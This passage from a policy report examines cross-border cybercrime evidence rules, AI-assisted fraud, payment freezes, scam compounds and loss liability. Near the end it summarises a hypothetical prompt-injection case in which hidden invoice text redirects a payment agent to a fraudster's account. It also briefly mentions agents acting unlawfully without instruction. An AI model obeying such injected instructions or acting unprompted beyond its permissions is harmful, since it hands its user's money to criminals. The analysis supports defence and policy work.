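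The case raised much the same issue as the FBI's search of Vasily Gorshkov's computer in Russia, except that Microsoft already had lawful control of the Dublin server. An order to a company about its own files is easier to reconcile with the *Lotus* rule, because the state exercises its power within its own territory.

Two lower-court judges sided with the government, but in July 2016 a federal appeals court in New York sided with Microsoft. It reasoned that Congress normally legislates only for the United States and that the 1986 Act was mainly meant to protect users' privacy. In the court's view, the invasion of privacy would occur in Ireland, where Microsoft would seize the messages.

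The decision made a warrant's reach depend heavily on how a company stored its files. A drug dealer in New York could put his email out of reach of an American warrant by telling Microsoft that he lived in Ireland. Google's system moved data between countries automatically, so investigators might not know which government to ask. Several judges elsewhere in the country declined to follow the appeals court and ordered Google to produce its data.

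The Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case in February 2018. The following month Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which requires providers to produce data within their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. The government obtained a new warrant under the Act, and in April the Court declared the original dispute moot. As LexBlog explains, the Act's requirement applies to providers subject to US jurisdiction, which can include foreign companies.

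This settled American law but could not change the law in Ireland, where EU data protection rules limit the transfer of personal data in response to a foreign court order unless the order rests on an international agreement. A provider can therefore face an American order to produce data that EU law bars it from transferring. The CLOUD Act lets the provider ask an American judge to cancel such an order, but only if the order conflicts with the law of an approved partner country and the customer is neither an American nor a US resident. In other cases, a judge may still weigh the two countries' interests under older case law.

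The conflict remains a diplomatic problem. In November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to answer foreign objections to the Act, according to TechCentral's *US pushes back as the world tries to keep data out of* (2026). EconoTimes (2026), citing Reuters, reports that France and the EU were considering protections against foreign legal demands.

### Letting partner countries ask the company

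The CLOUD Act also addressed the German police's problem in the Hamburg example. It allows the United States to make agreements that let a partner country's investigators get messages from American providers without going through an American court. The Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026) calls such an agreement "a standing authorization". The partner country must meet standards on privacy and human rights. Each order must concern a serious crime, identify a particular person or account, and be subject to review by a judge or another independent authority in the partner country.

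Only two CLOUD Act agreements are in force, one with the United Kingdom since 3 October 2022 and one with Australia since 31 January 2024. The United States has held talks with Canada and the European Union but has not concluded an agreement with either. CSIS's *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements* describes the British and Australian agreements as "relatively easy deals to strike". Both countries are close American allies with similar legal systems, so their success is weak evidence that the model could work with India or Brazil.

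Under the British agreement, a detective in Manchester sends an order to a unit at the Home Office, which checks it and serves it on the American company. The Record's *United Kingdom given right to directly request data from American companies* explains that the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs does the same for American investigators. British orders may not target Americans or people in the United States. If a provider thinks an order falls outside the agreement, it can object to the Home Office and then to the Justice Department, which can block the order.

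The agreement does not itself compel a provider to answer an order. The U.S. Department of Justice says an order's legal effect comes "solely from the law of the Issuing Party". American law no longer forbids the provider to answer a British order, but the provider can be punished for refusing only under British law. This matters little for large companies with staff and money in Britain, but a small American provider with no British business might ignore the order.

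British authorities sent American providers more than 20,000 orders in the agreement's first two years, while American authorities sent British providers 63, according to the Justice Department's November 2024 report to Congress. The imbalance is unsurprising because so many people in Britain use American services. Nearly all the British orders were for live interception of communications rather than stored records. American authorities could not conduct such wiretaps for a foreign investigation through mutual legal assistance, so the agreement gave British investigators a new power as well as a quicker procedure.

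Salgado (2025), in *Witness Statement of Richard Salgado and Exhibits*, argues that letting trusted governments request data directly from providers also serves American interests, including the competitiveness of American companies. If a British detective is investigating a British suspect for a crime against a British victim, the email provider's location is a weak reason to involve an American judge. That argument is good for stored records but less convincing for wiretaps, which intrude on everyone who contacts the suspect, including Americans whom the order is not allowed to target.

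### Encryption and the British demand to Apple

An order is useful only if the company can read the data. Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature of its iCloud storage service, keeps the encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple can't read most of what those users store, even if a judge orders it to.

In January 2025 the British government served Apple with a technical capability notice, a secret order requiring a company to be able to provide data when the authorities lawfully ask for it. A court filing indicated that the notice covered iCloud users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. The following month Apple stopped offering optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud in Britain. In August the American government said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but Britain later issued a new order, according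 to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. The new order reportedly covered only British users.

The British government refused to confirm that any notice existed until the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about government surveillance, confirmed it in November 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. It plans to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

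Channel Insider's *Apple Challenges New UK Demand for Access to Encrypted iCloud Data* reports that Apple argues it cannot create special access for the police without weakening security for other users. A criminal or foreign spy might use the same access. The concern has some basis, because in 2024 Chinese hackers who broke into American telephone companies copied information they had collected for court-ordered surveillance. EFF (2025), an American digital rights group, thinks limiting the demand to British users does not make it any better.

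The government replied that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that "the online world is no different". It said it never has direct access to a company's systems, and that the notice only requires Apple to keep an ability it has used to help the police for years. The comparison with a home is incomplete, because a warrant for one house does not require every builder to keep a spare key. But the government is right that Apple can read much of what ordinary iCloud users store. By withdrawing the optional feature, Apple left British users with roughly the protection most of its customers have by default.

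The dispute is partly separate from the CLOUD Act. Under the Act, an agreement may neither require companies to be able to decrypt data nor forbid them to do so. Britain's power to issue the notice comes from its own Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, so ending the agreement would not cancel the notice. However, direct access makes the notice more useful, because a detective can quickly obtain whatever Apple can still read.

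### Preserving records and asking for names

Most countries have no CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, and many of the records they need are elsewhere. The Budapest Convention partly solves this problem. It had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). One party can ask another to make a provider keep data while the requesting state prepares a full request for it. The provider must then keep the data for at least 60 days. Each party also runs a 24-hour contact point, so investigators need not wait for an office abroad to open.

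Preservation is quicker than disclosure because the requesting state does not receive any private data yet. For the same reason, the convention generally does not let a state refuse a preservation request merely because the conduct is not a crime under its own law. The convention also covers attacks routed through several countries. If a state carrying out a preservation request finds that a provider in another country carried the traffic, it must quickly give the requesting state enough information to identify that provider and the path the communication took. In the Hamburg example, this might let the police find the next server before its records disappeared.

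A contact point can do only what its own country's law permits. According to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*, 54% of states had specific powers over electronic evidence broadly in place by the end of 2025. Many of the others relied on general rules about search and seizure. Those rules may allow police to seize a computer, but seizing a machine that thousands of people share is a poor way to preserve one customer's records.

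The convention's Second Additional Protocol would let an investigator order a provider in another member country to disclose subscriber information, such as a customer's name, address and payment details, but not messages. If the provider does not answer within 30 days, the investigator can ask the provider's government to enforce the order. The protocol also sets deadlines for governments to obtain some traffic data for each other, and creates faster procedures for emergencies.

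The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect, and on 2 June 2026 it had four: Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia. Another 48 countries, including the United States, had signed but not ratified it. It opened for signature in May 2022, and four years later nobody could yet use its procedures. Countries often have to change their laws before ratifying, because a provider might otherwise break privacy law by answering a foreign order.

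### The EU's ten-day orders

The European Union went further with its e-Evidence Regulation, which began to apply on 18 August 2026. An authority in one EU country can now send a binding order directly to a provider's office or representative in another (Judge-Raza, 2026, *EU e-Evidence*). Providers from outside the EU that offer services there must appoint someone to receive these orders. Denmark does not take part.

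A provider normally has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency, such as an imminent threat to someone's life. Before the Regulation, the main EU procedure for getting evidence from another member state allowed up to 120 days. These are legal limits, and it is too early to know how long providers will actually take. A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover.

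The safeguards depend on what data the investigator wants. A prosecutor can order subscriber information for any crime. Only a judge can approve an order for messages, and usually only for a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The issuing authority must also notify the provider's country, unless it has good reason to think that the crime happened in its own country and the suspect lives there. Once notified, the provider's country normally has ten days to refuse, for example to protect press freedom or prevent a manifest breach of fundamental rights.

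Many of these orders will go to Ireland, which the Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026) describes as a hub for large technology companies. If Irish officials receive thousands of notices, they may have little time to examine any of them closely within ten days. The Regulation makes evidence easier to obtain, but it leaves a small country with much of the work of protecting other Europeans' rights.

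The Regulation applies regardless of where a provider stores its data, as does the CLOUD Act, which many Europeans dislike for that reason. The main difference is that EU members have agreed to common rules and share a court that can interpret them. The United States has not agreed to those rules, so an American provider could face an EU order for messages that the Stored Communications Act forbids it to disclose. An agreement between the EU and the United States could remove that conflict, and the two sides resumed talks in March 2023.

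The table compares these procedures with the newer UN Convention against Cybercrime, which is not yet in force.

| Procedure | Who may ask | Who must answer | Deadline | Who reviews it | Main grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | A state's central authority | The other state | Usually none | Officials, and often a court, in the provider's country | Dual criminality, political offences, national interests |
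| US–UK agreement | The designated office in either country | The provider, if the issuing country's law binds it | Set by the order | A judge or independent authority in the issuing country | The order falls outside the agreement |
| Budapest preservation | A contact point or other authority | The other state, which makes the provider keep the data | Promptly; the data must last at least 60 days | Officials in the provider's country | Political offences, national interests, sometimes dual criminality |
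| Second Protocol, subscriber information | An authority in a member country | The provider, but its own state must enforce the order | 30 days | The issuing authority; the provider's state may require notice | If it requires notice, the provider's state can object |
| EU e-Evidence | A judge, or a prosecutor for basic data | The provider's office or representative in the EU | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | The issuing authority, and the provider's country in some cases | Legal privilege, press freedom, fundamental rights, double jeopardy, sometimes dual criminality |
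| UN Convention | A central authority or contact point | The other state | No fixed deadline for disclosure | Officials or courts in the provider's country | Dual criminality, national interests, persecution |

The faster procedures move most of the review from the provider's country to the investigator's. This makes sense when the two countries trust each other's courts. If they don't, the slow review in the provider's country may be the only serious check a suspect gets.

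### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The UN General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, after a process Russia started. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion,’* describes the result as much narrower than Russia's original proposal. Members must criminalise hacking, online fraud, the sexual exploitation of children online and the sharing of intimate images without consent. They must also give their own investigators powers to preserve, obtain and intercept data.

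Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)* explains that the duty to share evidence also covers other offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A state could therefore ask for emails about a murder even if no computer was used to commit it. Like the Budapest Convention, the treaty also creates a round-the-clock network of contact points.

Critics object that this definition of a serious crime depends on the penalty, not the conduct. If a government punishes insults to its president with five years in prison, it could ask another country for the identity of an anonymous critic. The other country may refuse if the insult is not a crime there, or if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose of the request is to punish someone for their political opinions. But the treaty does not require it to refuse, and each member largely decides how its own law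 protects rights. Two repressive governments could help each other, and a busy ministry elsewhere might not recognise that a request about "fraud" is political.

Supporters say the treaty includes human rights safeguards, a point also made by UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office. They add that some countries have few other ways to get help. The UN treaty is open to every UN member, whereas states outside Europe need an invitation to join the Budapest Convention. GI-TOC, a research group on organised crime, sees the UN treaty as a way to improve cooperation and train investigators in poorer countries. *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (Agusman and Rosandry, 2026) urges Indonesia, which signed in September 2026, to ratify the treaty before criminal groups get ahead of the law.

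Repressive governments can already exchange evidence without a treaty, so the convention may only modestly increase cooperation between them. The bigger danger is probably that it gives them a respectable reason to expand surveillance at home and a regular channel for sending requests to democracies. How much harm those requests do depends on how carefully the democracies review them. The convention's benefits are also uncertain, because a formal duty to help does not give a poor country more staff to trace servers.

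The next dispute is over a supplementary protocol. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that China has proposed making it a crime to deliberately spread false information using AI. Russia's draft covers extremism, offences involving historical content and the criminal use of AI. The EU and Britain want evidence of a gap in existing law before they agree to new offences. Anjum and Abdalla make a good case for that restraint, arguing that using AI does not automatically make an act a new kind of crime. For example, the convention already covers fraud committed with a cloned voice.

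*The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed the convention by 4 December 2026, but only three had ratified it. The convention will take effect 90 days after the 40th ratification. After 72 signatures at the opening ceremony in Hanoi, GI-TOC expected that reaching 40 ratifications "should not take long". The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, lists ratifications by Qatar on 4 February 2026, Azerbaijan on 15 April and Viet Nam on 17 April. Việt Nam News also reported that Viet Nam was the third country to ratify. Many more countries signed over the following months, but none of them ratified it.

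The first three members have also accepted only parts of the treaty. Qatar rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, citing Islamic law, its own legislation and its social values. All three opted out of the clause that would let another member take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. If one of them wrongly refused to hand over evidence, the requesting state could complain but could not take the case to court under the treaty.

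### What faster evidence cannot fix

A quick answer may not identify the suspect. The provider in the Hamburg case might report within eight hours that the account belongs to "John Smith", who gave a false address and paid with a stolen card. The IP address he logged in from might lead to the Tor network or to an innocent person's computer that he had hacked. Investigators would then have to look for a mistake, such as the email in which Alexey Ivanov gave his own name. Direct orders would help them check more leads, but only if the suspect had left some.

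A provider also cannot produce a record it never made or has already deleted. A preservation order saves only the records that exist when it arrives, and there may be none if the victim took a year to notice the break-in. Governments could require companies to keep everyone's records in advance, but that means collecting data about millions of people who are not suspects. The EU's highest court struck down an EU law of this kind in 2014 because it intruded too far on privacy. AI may make missing records more common. A company that hosts an AI agent can log what the agent does, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, which may leave no log with any company.

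The faster procedures also depend on cooperation from a state or from a company that could lose business by refusing. An EU order can't compel a hosting company in Russia that has no business in the EU. Russia signed the UN Convention, but the United States has not, so the treaty would not currently help the FBI obtain records from Chelyabinsk. Even a member state can delay a request or cite its national interests to refuse it.

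In the enforcement chain's invented cross-border example, perfect evidence would raise the share of crimes that end in a sanction only from 1.2% to 2.4%. If faster records also raised the chance of identifying the offender from 40% to 60%, the share would reach 3.6%. That is still well below the 10% for local crimes, entirely because offenders abroad are less likely to be taken into custody.

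## Who can stop AI-enabled fraud run from another country?

In Britain, the National Assessment Centre (2026), which assesses serious crime for the government, calls the fraud threat "typically overseas, online and tech-enabled". A scammer abroad may never face arrest, but he depends on companies close to his victim. A phone company carries his call, a platform shows his advertisement, and a local bank often receives the money before it leaves the country. Any of them can stop a fraud without a foreign government's help if it acts soon enough. The police have less time because they usually hear about a fraud only after the victim has paid.

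### What AI changes in a scam

Criminals ran investment frauds by phone and email long before chatbots existed. A scammer has to find someone with savings, win that person's trust and ask for money, and AI can reduce the work at every stage. Software can search profiles and leaked records for likely targets. A chatbot can then write to them in fluent Japanese or Finnish, even if the scammer speaks neither language.

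Impersonation has become easier too. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes investment clubs that use AI-generated videos of celebrities and chief executives, and "distress" scams in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. The City of London Police, the lead British force for fraud, has received reports from victims who believe criminals used cloned voices to get past telephone banking checks.

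AI also lets one operator handle many more victims. The FBI says scammers can quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target. Suppose a scammer spends $10 of a worker's time on each conversation, and one target in 100 pays. Each success costs him $1,000, so he ignores anyone with less than that to lose. If software cuts the cost of a conversation to ten cents, each success costs him $10, and he can profit from deceiving much poorer people.

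Fraud split into many small thefts is also hard for the police to handle. A gang that takes $500 from one person in each of a thousand towns leaves each local force with a minor crime and a suspect abroad. Axios' *AI is reinventing crime and cops aren't ready* says that local agencies are trained and funded to chase one case at a time. The gang's crimes look serious only when someone combines the reports from different towns.

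### How much fraud involves AI?

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the London security institute RUSI, cites a 370% rise in British fraud reports that name AI as a factor. The figure comes from the annual assessment of Report Fraud, the national reporting service. The City of London Police gives counts of 193 reports in 2024–25 and 956 in 2025–26, a rise of 395%, so the two percentages presumably come from slightly different data. Reported losses grew from £1.2 million to £9.6 million.

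Both years' counts are small compared with total fraud. London Assembly's *The impact of AI on online fraud in London* (2026) cites a survey estimate of more than 4 million frauds in England and Wales in the year to September 2025, or about 4,200 for every report that named AI. City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026) puts British victims' losses to investment fraud alone at £879.8 million in 2025, more than 90 times the losses labelled as AI-related. Some of the rise in AI reports may reflect publicity about AI, or the launch of a new reporting service in December 2025, partway through the second year.

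The American figures are larger. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These were 2.2% of all complaints, and the losses were 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and distress scams for a little over $5 million. The FBI did not use the AI label before 2025, so its figures can't yet show a trend.

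Both services rely on victims to recognise when scammers have used AI. The FBI notes that investment fraud of all kinds cost more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims do not realise how much scammers use AI. That is plausible, but the same gap between total losses and reported AI losses would appear if most scammers still wrote their own messages. Victims can also make the opposite mistake and blame AI for an ordinary forgery.

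Global estimates are even less helpful. INTERPOL, the organisation through which national police forces cooperate, put worldwide fraud losses at $442 billion in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *Interpol*, but that figure covers every kind of fraud. INTERPOL (2026) also says that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. This does not prove that AI caused the difference, since the best-organised gangs may also be the first to buy AI tools.

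Police and banks can usually act without establishing whether a scammer used AI, because fraud with a cloned voice is still fraud and a bank freezes the payment as it would in any other case.

### One fraud, hour by hour

In this invented case, a scammer abroad persuades a woman in Ohio that her son is in jail and needs $60,000.

| Time | What happens | Who can act | When the chance ends |
|---|---|---|---|
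| Monday 09:00 | She hears her son's cloned voice on a call from a false local number | Phone company: block the call or warn her | She answers and believes it |
| 09:20 | A "lawyer" sends bank details through a messaging app | Platform: close his account, if earlier victims reported it | She has the details |
| 10:30 | She asks her bank to wire the money | Her bank: question, delay or refuse the payment | The wire leaves |
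| 11:00 | The money reaches an account at a second bank | Second bank: hold an unusual deposit | Noon, when the account holder moves it |
| 12:00 | The money arrives at two more banks | Those banks: hold it | 14:00, when it goes to a cryptocurrency exchange |
| 14:00 | The account holders buy cryptocurrency | Exchange: delay withdrawals | 15:00, when the coins leave for a private wallet |
| 15:00 | The thief controls the coins directly | The coin's issuer, if it has one that can freeze coins | 20:00, when he swaps them for another kind |
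| 17:00 | She reaches her son, then calls her bank, the local police and the FBI | Her bank and the FBI: ask for freezes | The bank accounts are already empty |
| Tuesday 10:00 | The FBI traces the money to the exchange | FBI: get the customer's name and follow the coins | The thief stops using accounts that identify him |
| Wednesday | He sells the coins through a broker abroad | Foreign police: question the broker or seize the coins | The broker pays out |

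For the first eight hours, only private companies can act. The local police can take a report at 17:00 and perhaps visit the owner of the second account, if he lives nearby, but they have no quick way to stop the coins. Foreign police need a suspect or an address, and getting one may require the slow evidence requests that follow most cross-border crimes.

A short hold on the money or an earlier call for help would change the result. If the exchange held new customers' withdrawals for 24 hours, the coins would still be there on Tuesday morning, and the FBI would have five hours to spare. If the woman called her son at 11:30, her bank could ask the second bank for a freeze before the money moved again. The FBI's team can now pursue money into the next account, which it calls the "second hop".

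Cryptocurrency makes stolen money harder to trace, but not always impossible. INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026) describes a laundering scheme in Thailand that moved the proceeds of romance scams through several cryptocurrencies. Police still found a 20-year-old suspect whose wallet had processed more than $122.5 million in ten months.

Many real thieves also leave money in a bank for longer. In March 2025 an elderly home buyer in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million to a fake title company. After the theft was reported, the FBI's team had the account frozen and found payments from other victims in it. The account's owner had fallen for a different scam, whose operators wanted $1 million sent on to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government 1,500 miles away in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier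 freeze, the receiving bank questioned the payment, and the city's bank recalled it.

Official requests can also succeed where private ones fail. In August 2025 some home buyers lost $449,000 to a person posing as their lawyer. Their real lawyers tried to contact the receiving bank, without success. After the FBI asked for a freeze, the bank confirmed that it was holding the full amount.

### How often do rapid freezes work?

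In the cases the FBI's team took up in 2025, banks froze 58% of the money. Only 326 of the 3,900 cases went through the international procedure, but the average amount frozen in those was about $528,000, compared with $142,000 in domestic cases.

The FBI received more than a million complaints that year, so its team acted on only about one in 260, and the frozen money equalled about 3% of all reported losses. More than half of those losses involved cryptocurrency, which a bank freeze can't recover once it has been moved elsewhere. When several victims have paid into one frozen account, as in the Missouri case, someone must also work out how to divide the money.

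INTERPOL runs a similar procedure called I-GRIP (Global Rapid Intervention of Payments). Police in the victim's country use it to ask police in the receiving country to block a transfer. It can work even several days after the money is sent. On 19 July 2024, a Singapore firm sent $42.3 million to a false supplier's account in Timor-Leste. The firm reported the fraud on 23 July, and two days later the authorities had secured $39 million, or 92%, according to INTERPOL's *Police recover over USD 40 million from international email scam*. A Korean steel company recovered all of the $3.91 million it had sent to Dubai, according to INTERPOL's *USD 439 million recovered in global financial crime operation*.

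These are successes that INTERPOL chose to publicise. INTERPOL says countries used the procedure to intercept more than $200 million soon after its launch in 2022. But Finextra's *Sibos* reports that an INTERPOL officer at a banking conference in 2024 could not release statistics on the procedure's use, and INTERPOL does not appear to have published a success rate since. Its Operation First Light intercepted $293 million across 97 countries in the first four months of 2026, but nobody can tell whether that was a good result without knowing how much money the victims had asked police to stop.

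Warning victims before they send money avoids the race to recover it. In 2025 the FBI's Operation Level Up contacted 3,780 people whom investigators had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% did not know they were being defrauded. The operation stopped one woman from selling her house to invest $500,000. The FBI estimates that it saved the victims $226 million in total, though that figure depends on how much more they would have sent.

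On 19 November 2026, the US government announced a Threat Disruption Center to sort victims' complaints and share information with companies. *DOJ, DHS partner on new unit tackling scams and cybercrime* (Greig, 2026) reports that the centre had already moved against more than 1,600 scam websites and added over 6,600 cryptocurrency wallet addresses to a screening network. An exchange that checks the network can refuse to send a customer's money to a listed wallet.

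### Raiding the scam compounds

The FBI says organised groups in Southeast Asia carry out most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. Many of these groups work from compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. *US, Britain to coordinate on scam center takedowns* (Greig, 2026) reports that trafficking victims do most of the scamming, while Chinese gangs run the compounds with the help of compromised local officials. Investigators of the Osage murders also needed help from officials who were aiding the criminals.

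The United States launched the Scam Center Strike Force in November 2025 to pursue these groups. It has more than 150 staff, including prosecutors, FBI and tax agents, and postal inspectors. They can't raid a compound in Cambodia on their own authority, so they charge its leaders, seize cryptocurrency and work with American internet companies to cut off its services. They can also help governments that want to act. The US Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026) reports that a team went to Madagascar to help take down 13 Chinese-run compounds.

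The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Largest-Ever Crackdown on Scammers* (2026) reports that the wider American crackdown has covered more than 800 defendants in over 400 cases since 6 March 2026, and quotes the FBI director's figure of nearly $17 billion in seizures. The defendants include people convicted or sentenced in that period, some of whom may have been charged earlier. About $15 billion in bitcoin came from a single investigation, into the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group and its chief executive, Chen Zhi. The $17 billion probably includes that seizure, which would leave about $2 billion from everything else.

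Seizures hurt the gangs, but the gangs can open compounds elsewhere. By October 2026 the Strike Force had restrained more than $1 billion in cryptocurrency. It was also expanding its operations because Chinese-linked groups had spread to Africa and Europe, according to Alaska Native News' *Scam Center Strike Force Expands Reach to Target Global Crime Syndicates* (2026). Police pressure in Asia may have driven the groups out, but they might have expanded anyway because the business is profitable.

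Some governments cooperate more readily. Since 2022 the FBI and Indian police have made more than 475 arrests in 27 joint operations against call centres. In December 2025 Indian investigators arrested six people in Noida over frauds against more than 600 Americans. The FBI had combined victims' complaints and linked $48.7 million in reported losses to the group, which encouraged the Indian authorities to pursue it.

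#### The US-UK memorandum

On 3 September 2026 American officials signed a memorandum with Britain's National Crime Agency and prosecutors. The two countries agreed to run parallel investigations, share information and "discuss which jurisdictions to bring specific cases of common interest". Discussing jurisdiction early could prevent the kind of trouble that arose over Lauri Love.

However, the memorandum only helps two countries with many victims choose between their own courts, and it doesn't give either of them custody of a gang leader in Myanmar. Its more immediate benefit may be joint operations with technology companies, and the two countries planned one in London for early October. *West African scammers targeted in joint international government-industry operation* (Starks, 2026) reports that an operation that month led to 28 arrests, the rescue of 117 trafficking victims and the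 removal of more than 3.7 million fraudulent accounts. Companies can remove accounts on this scale without anyone being arrested, though scammers can open new ones.

#### Workers who are also victims

A worker who deceives a pensioner because a guard will beat him if he refuses is both a participant in fraud and a victim of trafficking. Police who raid a compound may find hundreds of coerced workers alongside willing scammers. If they arrest everyone, they can report a large number of arrests even though the managers may be somewhere else. Deporting everyone removes witnesses who could identify those managers.

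*DOJ Charges More Than 800 in Massive Scam Crackdown, Recovers Billions* (Chastain, 2026) reports that the American crackdown dismantled 29 compounds and rescued more than 2,200 trafficked workers. INTERPOL says scam centres involve hundreds of thousands of people worldwide, many of them coerced, so most remain out of reach. It also finds that the leaders are hard to identify because they hide behind intermediaries and shell companies. A worker who can safely describe his boss may therefore help investigators more than another arrest would.

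### Who should bear the loss?

Most stolen money is never recovered, so a legal system must decide whether the victim or a company should pay. One reason to make the company pay is that doing so may prevent more fraud. Suppose a bank delays 1,000 suspicious payments for a day, and 20 of them prove to be frauds of £8,000 each. The delay could save £160,000. If the inconvenience costs each of the 980 honest customers £20, the total is £19,600, so the delay is worthwhile. But a bank that never pays for fraud has little reason to delay payments, because the savings go to others and it has to handle the complaints.

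American federal law generally requires banks to refund payments that a customer did not authorise, but not payments that a scammer tricked the customer into making, so the woman in Ohio would probably bear the loss. The rule encourages people to be careful, but voice-cloning scams work by making even careful parents panic.

Britain places more of the loss on banks. Since October 2024 they have had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses for authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks the victim into approving a transfer. The sending and receiving banks normally share the cost, up to £85,000 a claim, so the receiving bank has a reason to look for customers who let criminals use their accounts.

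The British rule needs no foreign cooperation, but it covers only transfers between accounts in the United Kingdom. It does not protect a victim who pays an overseas account directly, or one who buys cryptocurrency in her own name and then sends it to a scammer. Refunds also leave the thief with the money, and they reduce fraud only if banks respond by stopping more payments.

Platforms may earn money from a scam advertisement without paying for the resulting fraud. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on rules under which a platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it would have to compensate a bank that had refunded the victim. Singapore has made phone companies responsible for certain phishing losses if the bank did its duty and the phone company did not. Such rules put the cost on the company that missed a chance to stop the fraud, but investigators must first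 establish which company that was. Victims would not have to wait for that finding if the bank refunded them first and the companies settled their dispute afterwards.

### When the fraudster deceives an AI agent

Fraudsters can also target the AI assistants that people ask for help. The shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and its new owner took down the website. Criminals then set up copies of the site to defraud its former customers. According to RUSI, a scam-checking service found that ChatGPT included some of these copies in its answers to shoppers. A shopper who gets such an answer still decides whether to pay, but an AI agent may complete the purchase itself.

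RUSI imagines a very small business that uses an agent to pay invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, a trick known as prompt injection. The agent pays the fraudster. The owner never sees the instruction or approves that particular payment.

British law offers two ways to get the money back, but RUSI concludes that neither clearly applies. A bank must refund an unauthorised payment, but it could argue that the owner authorised this one by letting the agent settle invoices. The newer reimbursement rule covers businesses of this size, but it concerns a fraudster who sets out to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived software.

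The owner's case for a refund depends largely on what she allowed the agent to do. If she told it to pay only existing suppliers at bank details she had checked, then a payment to a new account went beyond her permission, and the bank should treat it as unauthorised. If she let the agent choose whom to pay, her case is weaker. A bank could record such limits when a customer connects an agent, and require the customer to approve any new recipient. That would also stop many fraudulent payments and so avoid disputes over the loss.

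The agent's developer might be able to prevent the fraud more cheaply than the bank by training the agent to ignore instructions hidden in documents. But neither British route gives the business a claim against the developer, which may be in another country. The customer's own bank is easier to regulate and sue, so lawmakers may be tempted to make it pay for failures it could not have fixed. Agents still account for a small share of commerce. The department store John Lewis says they make up 2.5% of searches, up from 0.3% a year earlier.

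### The power to block a stranger's account

Stopping more payments requires banks and exchanges to watch more people and act on weaker evidence. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026) examines how AI changes suspicion in banks' anti-money-laundering systems. Suspicion has long allowed intervention without proof, but it traditionally came from an official or bank employee in a known country. Now it increasingly comes from automated analysis of data that moves between countries. A person can become a suspect wherever the data reaches, even if no state has formally claimed jurisdiction. Pavlidis et al. call this "algorithmic extraterritoriality" and argue that it makes suspicion harder to locate, explain or contest.

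Suppose an American company adds a wallet to a shared list of suspicious wallets, and a shopkeeper in Kenya later accepts a payment from it. An exchange in Dubai sees the connection and blocks her account. The *Lotus* rule does not protect her, because no American officer has exercised power in Kenya. The exchange may tell her only that its software found a risk, and she has no contract with the company that made the list. In this way, the countries and companies that control the largest data systems gain influence over people who have no vote in those countries and no access to their courts.

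Automated systems can accuse the wrong person, but the argument is about who holds power and does not measure how often this happens. Operation First Light blocked 31,014 bank accounts and identified 15,606 suspects. One suspect may control several accounts, so the difference does not show how many owners were innocent, but some could have been victims like the account holder in the Missouri case. A bank would have been right to stop payments from that account, but not to treat its owner as a career criminal.

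The objection is much weaker against a short hold than against an indefinite block. A one-day delay at the exchange could have saved the Ohio woman's money, and an honest customer would get access the next day. Someone who loses an account for months needs to know which company or authority accused them, and needs a way to challenge the accusation from their own country.

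## Who answers when an AI agent breaks into a computer system abroad?

When an AI agent breaks into a computer, investigators need to know whether anybody told it to. In directed misuse, a person uses an agent to commit an unlawful act. In an undirected incident, an agent does something, without being asked, that would be unlawful for a person. The computer's owner may suffer the same damage either way, but a criminal court will have trouble finding anyone guilty if nobody gave the order.

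Enforcement also fails at different stages for criminals and AI developers. Criminals who use agents hide their names and often live where the police can't reach them, so they are hard to identify and arrest. An AI developer is easy to identify and has offices, staff and money. But it may be the only party that knows about a break-in, in which case the victim can't report it unless the developer discloses it.

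### People who direct agents to attack

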